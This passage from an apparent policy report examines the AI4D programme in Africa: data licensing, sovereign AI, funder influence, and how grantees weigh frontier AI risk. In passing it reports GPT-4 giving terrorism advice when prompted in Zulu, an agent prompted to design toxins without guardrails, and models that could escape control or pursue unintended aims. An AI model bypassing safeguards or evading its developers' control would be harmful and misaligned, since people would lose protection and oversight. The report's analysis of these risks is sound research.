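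The terms are not yet clear enough for a start-up to rely on. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside the developing world, which would stop a Kenyan company from selling a Dholuo voice assistant to Dholuo speakers. CIPIT's *NOODL*, from the Kenyan research centre that helped draft the licence, does not mention this limit but says these users must keep the data within developing nations. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. The legal text should prevail, but a small company without a lawyer may not want to risk depending on that.

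Geography is also a crude measure of power. Tarkowski points out that Chinese AI companies are exempt from the extra obligation because China counts as a developing country, while a small charity in Portugal would have to meet it. Lelapa AI, a South African company, responded to a similar concern with a licence that distinguishes between Africa and the rest of the world. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried it on a speech dataset in isiXhosa.

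Enforcement is the bigger problem. Okorie and Omino concede that owners may not be able to trace data once it is public, and they want governments to set and enforce a standard for AI developers. A licence is also weak wherever the law lets companies train on public data without permission. If NOODL works, a large company may decide that a language with five million speakers is not worth the negotiation, and its speakers could wait longer for any product. Still, the licence gives the community a say that it would give up under CC0, and companies that value their reputation may comply.

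IDRC is not among the acknowledged funders of the NOODL licence. Okorie and Omino thank the Mozilla Foundation, the University of Pretoria and Meta, whose inclusion is odd because the licence is aimed at the power of large technology companies. IDRC has tended to favour openness, and its 2018 white paper supported open data. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, the donor group that IDRC and FCDO set up, wants local data to be a "digital public good". The Gates Foundation official told Cheney that the language data should be available to "model builders writ large", which includes the companies that worry Okorie and Omino.

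Funders could help without endorsing NOODL. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) reports that funders often require one of two very open licences, CC BY or CC0, which leaves communities little choice. Okorie and Omino ask funders to let grantees choose from a range of licences instead. This would cost IDRC almost nothing and would be a practical test of its commitment to local leadership.

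### Buying chips or adapting models

Several Southern governments want to go further and build national AI systems on their own computers. Vota (2026) argues in *Sovereign AI* that this mostly benefits the companies that sell the chips. He notes that its loudest advocate is Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who told a Dubai summit in 2024 that "every country needs sovereign AI". The governments' own plans also show their dependence on foreign companies. Kenya's policy names Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta as investors, and Nigeria's strategy lists several American companies among the stakeholders who helped formulate it.

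A product can be useful even if its seller has an interest in promoting it, and Vota accepts that dependence on foreign AI is a strategic risk. His stronger argument is that few countries can afford to train a leading model once, let alone every year. A national data centre also needs imported chips, and later newer ones, so a country that builds one gains some control over where its data is stored but still depends on the supplier.

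His alternative is to adapt open models, whose files anyone can download, and run them locally. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) supports this with an event from June 2026. Three days after the American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, a US export-control order barred foreigners from using it, and the company switched it off worldwide. Newer versions have since been released to the public, but a clinic that had built its service on Fable 5 would have lost that service without warning, whereas the US government cannot switch off a small model that already runs on a health worker's phone.

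Adapting open models is a more realistic goal for most poorer countries, and it suits AI4D's strengths. It takes local data, people who can test the results in local languages, and modest computing power, all of which AI4D funds. It does not bring independence, because the open models come mostly from American and Chinese companies, which could stop releasing new ones. The small models that fit on a phone are also weaker than the best commercial systems. But a country keeps the models it has already downloaded, which gives it limited but valuable control.

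The Cape Town cluster will also use imported chips, so Vota's criticism partly applies to it. But universities will share it, and nobody expects it to produce a national rival to the leading models. It would be a good investment if researchers used it to adapt models that clinics and schools then ran themselves, but not if it mainly served as a symbol of sovereignty.

### Dependence on the funders

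According to Vota, Kenya's AI policy acknowledges that heavy reliance on international organisations and private companies may limit the autonomy of local AI work. AI4D is one such international funder. Its highest governing body is an executive committee of one senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC, who review its strategy and approve its budgets. No Southern researcher or government has a seat. Grantees have some influence below that level. They helped design the programme's monitoring at a workshop in Dakar, and IDRC also consulted local experts on its language work, but IDRC and FCDO can decline their advice.

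Canadian security policy further limits the choice of partners. Canada bars its research funders from supporting researchers affiliated with "Named Research Organizations", institutions in China, Russia and Iran that the government lists as national security risks. According to FCDO, IDRC will apply these guidelines, which could stop it from funding certain institutions in the Indo-Pacific. In April 2025, IDRC was studying publication records to see how many researchers in the region had such ties.

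Canada may have good reasons for the rule, since AI research can have military uses. But a university in Southeast Asia might reasonably want to work with both Canadian and Chinese laboratories, and the rule could force it to choose. Sovereignty includes the freedom to choose one's partners, which the funder restricts here to protect its own security.

A different concern is that some private partners stand to gain from the open data they help pay for. Google.org and the Gates Foundation both belong to the Funders Collaborative, which says its members have committed more than US$100 million. The languages hub also joined Google.org, the Gates Foundation and Microsoft in a separate call that selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that would improve with better African language data. Their support does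 not prove that they steer the research, and they bring computing power and technical help that few other donors can offer. Uyi Stewart of the non-profit Data.org told Cheney that without trained African practitioners, big technology companies could end up as the main users of such datasets.

Donors can also leave. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had agreed to help pay for the compute initiative before the US government dismantled the agency in early 2025. IDRC still describes the initiative as partly a joint project with USAID but does not say how much US funding arrived or who covered any shortfall.

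Britain, which provides most of AI4D's money, is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Bond (2025), the network of British aid charities, calculates that FCDO's programme budget will fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. FCDO has not announced a cut to AI4D, but its budget is tight. According to ICTworks, FCDO has allocated £70 million to its technology directorate for the three years to March 2029. By April 2025, FCDO had paid out only £6.5 million of the £53 million it had promised AI4D. If it spends the rest evenly and from that directorate's budget, AI4D will take up half of the £70 million.

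Canada is unlikely to fill a funding gap. Its federal budget of November 2025 cut CAD2.7 billion from international assistance over four years, and IDRC gets most of its income from Parliament. Laboratories and computer clusters need money for salaries, electricity and new chips long after a grant ends. The University of Cape Town plans to pay for the cluster from its normal equipment budget and may charge industry users, but a poorer university might not be able to do the same.

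In response to such concerns, IDRC says that Southern researchers lead the work, and its president, Julie Delahanty, describes Canada as "a real partner and ally" to emerging economies. IDRC also coordinates with other donors through the Funders Collaborative, whose members share information, avoid duplication and sometimes pool their money.

Local leadership is a good answer to the charge that AI4D merely extracts data. Universities in Ghana and South Africa keep the equipment, skills and datasets, and their researchers can use them for purposes donors didn't plan. It is a weaker answer to the charge that foreigners set the priorities, because leading a project is different from deciding which projects get money. IDRC could go further by giving Southern members votes on the executive committee.

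Coordination among donors has made the funding somewhat more secure, since the languages hub has several backers and could survive the loss of one. But when the main donors agree on a strategy, a researcher who disagrees with it has fewer places to apply for funding, a drawback IDRC does not discuss. Southern governments could provide an alternative by funding more of this research themselves, but AI4D does not measure whether they do.

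## How do IDRC's grantees respond to the focus on frontier AI risk?

IDRC-funded researchers who write about AI safety mostly accept that frontier AI could cause catastrophes, but they disagree about how much attention poor countries should give this risk. Some want to deal with present harms first, some want "AI safety" to include jobs and inequality, and some argue that African countries have their own reasons to worry about catastrophe. Several hold more than one of these views.

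### The case for putting frontier risk first

The frontier-risk framing is the view that AI governance should prioritize severe harms from the most capable models, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that people can no longer control. These risks became a major concern for governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Britain and Canada also announced AI4D's second phase around the time of the summit. The summit led to AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). At the Seoul summit of 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both set the threshold for "severe" at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric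 AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026).

There are good reasons to prioritize frontier AI risk. Checks have to come before a model's release because nobody can undo a pandemic. Only a few companies build frontier models, so checks on them protect users everywhere. Regulators have some experience with privacy and discrimination, but far less with testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. People who accept these reasons can still think that bias and job losses matter.

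A more contentious argument is that only the few countries producing cutting-edge AI need to coordinate. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the Bletchley summit, lists this among the reasons rich countries might prefer to talk among themselves. Accepting it would mean that most of the South could only wait for the result, and IDRC's grantees reject it whatever their view of catastrophic risk.

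### Who holds which view

Jonathan Shock, who directs the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, comes closest to arguing that present harms should come first. In *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, Julius (2025) reports that Shock said much of global safety work had focused on existential risks, and that he wanted urgent research on election disinformation, AI-driven surveillance and the labour market. But his complaint is about balance. He also called existential risks important, and his initiative is a partner in a fellowship on topics that include "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

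*Whose Safety?* (2026), apparently from outside IDRC's network, makes a harsher criticism. It reports that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm, and concludes that the field does not intend to save everyone from catastrophe. The absence is evidence of neglect, but it does not establish intent.

Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance and Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa want AI safety to cover a wider range of issues. Segun has argued that automation may cut off technology outsourcing as a route to development, according to the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). Timcke told a September 2025 webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). He regards technical safeguards and red-teaming (testers trying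 to make a model misbehave) as only part of the answer. In *Towards Tech Self-Determination*, Timcke (2024) had described imported technical standards as "a kind of shadow regulation", which suggests that safety depends partly on who writes the standards.

A wide definition of safety includes harms that people already suffer, but if it covers wages, water and elections, a ministry can say it is working on safety without ever testing a model.

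Gathoni Ireri and Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, argue that Africa needs its own work on catastrophic risk. Darlington Akogo of the health-technology company minoHealth AI made a similar case at the September webinar. He had prompted an AI agent, Moremi Bio, to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, and he warned that waiting for a disaster might leave no chance to act. Designing a toxin is much easier than making and releasing one, so his experiment shows potential for misuse rather than a working weapon.

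These positions are compatible. In February 2025 the researcher Chinasa Okolo complained at a Brookings (2025) webinar that safety narratives favour technical risk and neglect broader social harms. Three months later she co-wrote a policy brief that names human extinction as a possible result of advanced AI. Okolo gave the keynote at the launch of IDRC's safety hub but does not appear to be a grantee.

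### An African agenda with the funder among its authors

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025, is the broadest statement from grantees. Its 25 authors include staff of four organisations that AI4D supports: the Global Center, the University of Cape Town, KNUST in Ghana and Niyel in Senegal. Another author, Matthew Smith, works for IDRC and co-wrote its 2018 white paper. IDRC and the UK funded the work through AI4D, according to the reference list of Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). The abstract presents the paper as the work of researchers and practitioners from Africa, but it is hard to treat it as the grantees' independent view because a funder's employee co-wrote it, and it is not an official IDRC position either.

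Segun and colleagues accept that frontier models pose universal risks, although the effects will be unequal. They worry that influential states increasingly focus on the technical side of safety, and that global governance may then overlook AI's social and economic effects. They consider Africa more vulnerable to these effects.

They borrow their three risk categories from the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and fill them with African examples:

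- Malicious use covers police surveillance, election disinformation, mobile-money fraud and the online abuse of women. It also covers spying through foreign-supplied equipment.
- Malfunction covers bias and systems that work badly in Africa because their training data came mainly from Europe and America.
- Systemic risk covers the loss of outsourcing jobs, the water and energy that data centres use, and electronic waste.

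Using the report's categories makes the paper easier for safety institutes to use, but the paper barely covers two of the gravest risks. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the report's examples include biological attacks and loss of control. Segun and colleagues do not discuss biological attacks. They put "loss of control" in a heading, but the text below it is about autonomous weapons, mercenaries and terrorists who might hijack military systems, and does not consider an AI system that escapes human direction. The 2018 white paper had the same gap.

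The evidence for present harms is uneven too. OpenAI's report that it banned accounts involved in an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election is direct evidence of misuse. The claim that AI-altered audio inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election has weaker support. Segun and colleagues cite a BBC article, published a month before the vote, on misinformation about academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the claim, citing Segun and colleagues.

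Their most quotable figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index, which found evidence of concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%). A country needed only one government framework, government action or activity by a non-state actor to count, so a charity's project was enough even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence of all three. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they end in the month of the Bletchley summit and miss South Africa's 2024 policy framework. The figure is best read as a baseline from before most governments had heard of AI safety.

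The paper makes five proposals:

- Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
- Africa should have its own AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI and its risks.
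- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The forum could give African countries leverage, because one of its tasks would be to negotiate collectively with technology companies. The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for harmful content and help the authorities, among others, act quickly. Yet Segun and colleagues also warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and they describe how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts. Such a government could use the early warning system against its critics. Segun and colleagues do not say who would control it, and they give no costs for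 any of the five proposals.

### The hub in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. According to the hub's *About the Hub*, the university's AI Initiative leads it with the Global Center, and IDRC and FCDO fund it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first dedicated to policy and governance. IDRC expects the hub to bring African priorities into global safety debates and to strengthen democratic resilience, peace and inclusive development.

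Many of the same people had called for an African institute a month earlier, and the hub partly meets that demand. But it is a university laboratory with no legal power to inspect a model or delay its release. The UK government promised open-access research, risk-detection tools in several African languages, and training for students and policymakers, according to its press release *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*.

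AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines the hub's field quite narrowly, with safety meaning technical solutions that make AI systems reliable and security meaning defending them against deliberate attack. The effects on jobs and the environment that Segun and colleagues stress do not fit easily under either definition. The hub's own page is broader and emphasises harms to marginalised groups, particularly women and girls.

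Its most substantial output so far is the February 2026 paper by Ireri and colleagues. Five of the nine authors list the hub as an affiliation, but IDRC and FCDO supported only Shock's contribution. Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. They point out that a loss of US$200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's. Their threshold for Kenya would be about US$6.5 billion, a loss far too small to count under the companies' definitions.

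Developers could easily adopt this correction. It would have to supplement the existing threshold rather than replace it, because 5% of US GDP is more than US$1 trillion.

To examine how such a loss could come about, Ireri and colleagues treat risk as a combination of a hazard, a vulnerability in the system it strikes, and people's exposure to both. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and health workers are scarce. Developers may judge an AI medical assistant safe because a doctor can catch its mistakes, but a clinic without a doctor lacks that safeguard. The question is already practical, since in January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a US$50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

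The definition also requires that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would count as a social effect of AI, not a severe risk. This excludes many of the slow harms in the paper by Segun and colleagues, although Shock, Abungu and Stephanie Kasaon signed both papers. Their positions are consistent if they see addressing the two lists of harms as separate tasks, but a government with one small team still has to choose which to do first.

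Ireri and colleagues find no specifically African danger in misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Training methods and model designs are much the same everywhere, and a model that exploits a badly chosen target will do so in both Lagos and London. African languages and conditions may still expose a fault that tests elsewhere missed. Richer countries would then have a self-interested reason to pay for African testing, since the same fault could later appear at home.

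The hub's other work is at an earlier stage. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* lists the hub as a partner in a US$10,000 contest for tools that monitor harms or evaluate AI in African settings. The UCT AI Initiative's news listing, headed by *Google grant boosts UCT's AI-driven scientific breakthroughs*, includes a 2026–2028 master's fellowship at the hub to map AI-related harms and gaps in governance. That mapping would help decide which harms deserve priority, but its results may be two years away.

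Funders other than IDRC and FCDO also have an interest in the hub's direction. The Cape Town fellowship that covers gradual disempowerment has funding from frontier-safety donors, and its organisers hope its research will inform the hub's agenda, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. This is a fundraising page, so it is evidence of the organisers' ambitions, not of their influence on the hub. Still, if donors' priorities can shape research on AI for development, they can also shape research on catastrophic risk.

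### What African governments talk about

Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, who do not appear to be IDRC grantees, examined how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, and added national strategies and policy frameworks. They give the number of countries with strategies as twelve in their introduction but thirteen in their methods section and table.

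They read every document in full and rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and institutional detail. They sorted the speeches into three groups: those of "Development Champions", who say little about risk; "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation; and "Strategic Balancers", who combine ambition with some attention to governance. They also distinguished "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and bias, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and misaligned AI.

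All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low. When governments discussed risk, they focused overwhelmingly on proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to structural risks.

The emphasis on development is so consistent that a second reader would probably find it too. The finding on structural risk is less secure. The tables combine both kinds of risk in one safety score, so readers cannot check the claim against them. The boundary between the two kinds is also unclear. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy names data colonialism and the power of platforms as challenges, and both look structural by their own definition. Yet they conclude that structural risks seemingly get no attention, which goes further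 than their findings.

A sample of 35 statements, or about three per government, is too small for detailed comparisons between countries. Iluobe and Selvan say the sample was also too small and varied for computer-based text analysis. They left out some material because of language difficulties and included only occasions when AI was a central theme, which are perhaps when leaders are most likely to promote it. They report no test of whether two people would give the same ratings. They also have no comparison group outside Africa and acknowledge that putting adoption before governance is not uniquely African.

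### Is frontier risk a distraction?

The distraction argument holds that officials and researchers have limited time, so each hour spent on a hypothetical catastrophe is an hour not spent on harms that people already suffer. This is a serious objection for a ministry with a handful of AI specialists, but the evidence from African governments does not support the claim that frontier risk is crowding out present harms. If it were, official documents should discuss frontier risk at length. Iluobe and Selvan instead found that enthusiasm for development overshadowed safety of every kind.

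It is more plausible that frontier risk crowds out attention to social harm in international forums, where Segun and colleagues expect this to happen. Frontier developers and safety institutes set much of the agenda there, and African delegates have few chances to change it. But even if these forums do neglect social harm, they might still neglect it after dropping frontier risk.

Another objection is that safety is a luxury that governments should pay for only once people have electricity and schools. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already here. That is a good reason to deal with those problems, but it doesn't justify work on catastrophic risk. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reject the trade-off and argue that spending on safety helps long-term development. This is plausible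 for a hospital system that patients must trust, though the money still has to come from another budget.

The better reply is that a country can suffer from a frontier model it did not build. A pathogen designed with AI elsewhere could cross borders, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are weak. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, urge Southern countries to take such models seriously. Segun and colleagues cite them when saying that existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources could make AI's risks more severe in Africa. Wiaterek and colleagues also expect disproportionately severe effects in Africa. They cite the finding that GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when prompted in Zulu, an example of how a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language its developers barely tested.

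This defeats the claim that frontier risk is a rich country's problem, but a country exposed to a risk may be unable to reduce it. An African government can stop its own police from using facial recognition, though it has little influence over what a company in San Francisco trains. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore propose that the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries initiated, convene a working group and then set up a permanent task force on AI safety and security. The task force would pool scarce experts, and the working group could represent the region abroad and obtain risk information that others would not volunteer. Neither Wiaterek and colleagues nor Segun and colleagues ask African governments to press for slower frontier development.

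A small safety team would do best to start with work that addresses both kinds of harm. Testing models in Zulu or Kiswahili can reveal bad medical advice as well as instructions for an attack. Clinics that can keep working when an AI system fails are safer whether the cause is a power cut or a cyberattack. Research on how a model might deceive its developers is harder to justify at a national level, though a few African specialists could do it within international teams.

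Even taking part in shared testing does not guarantee a say in what gets tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three multilingual safety projects and finds that Africans did much of the language work but had little control. In one, Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili results with instruments from Singapore. Only one project included risks defined from African contexts, in the tasks Kenya contributed on fraud and phishing, and others still set the harm categories and the scoring.
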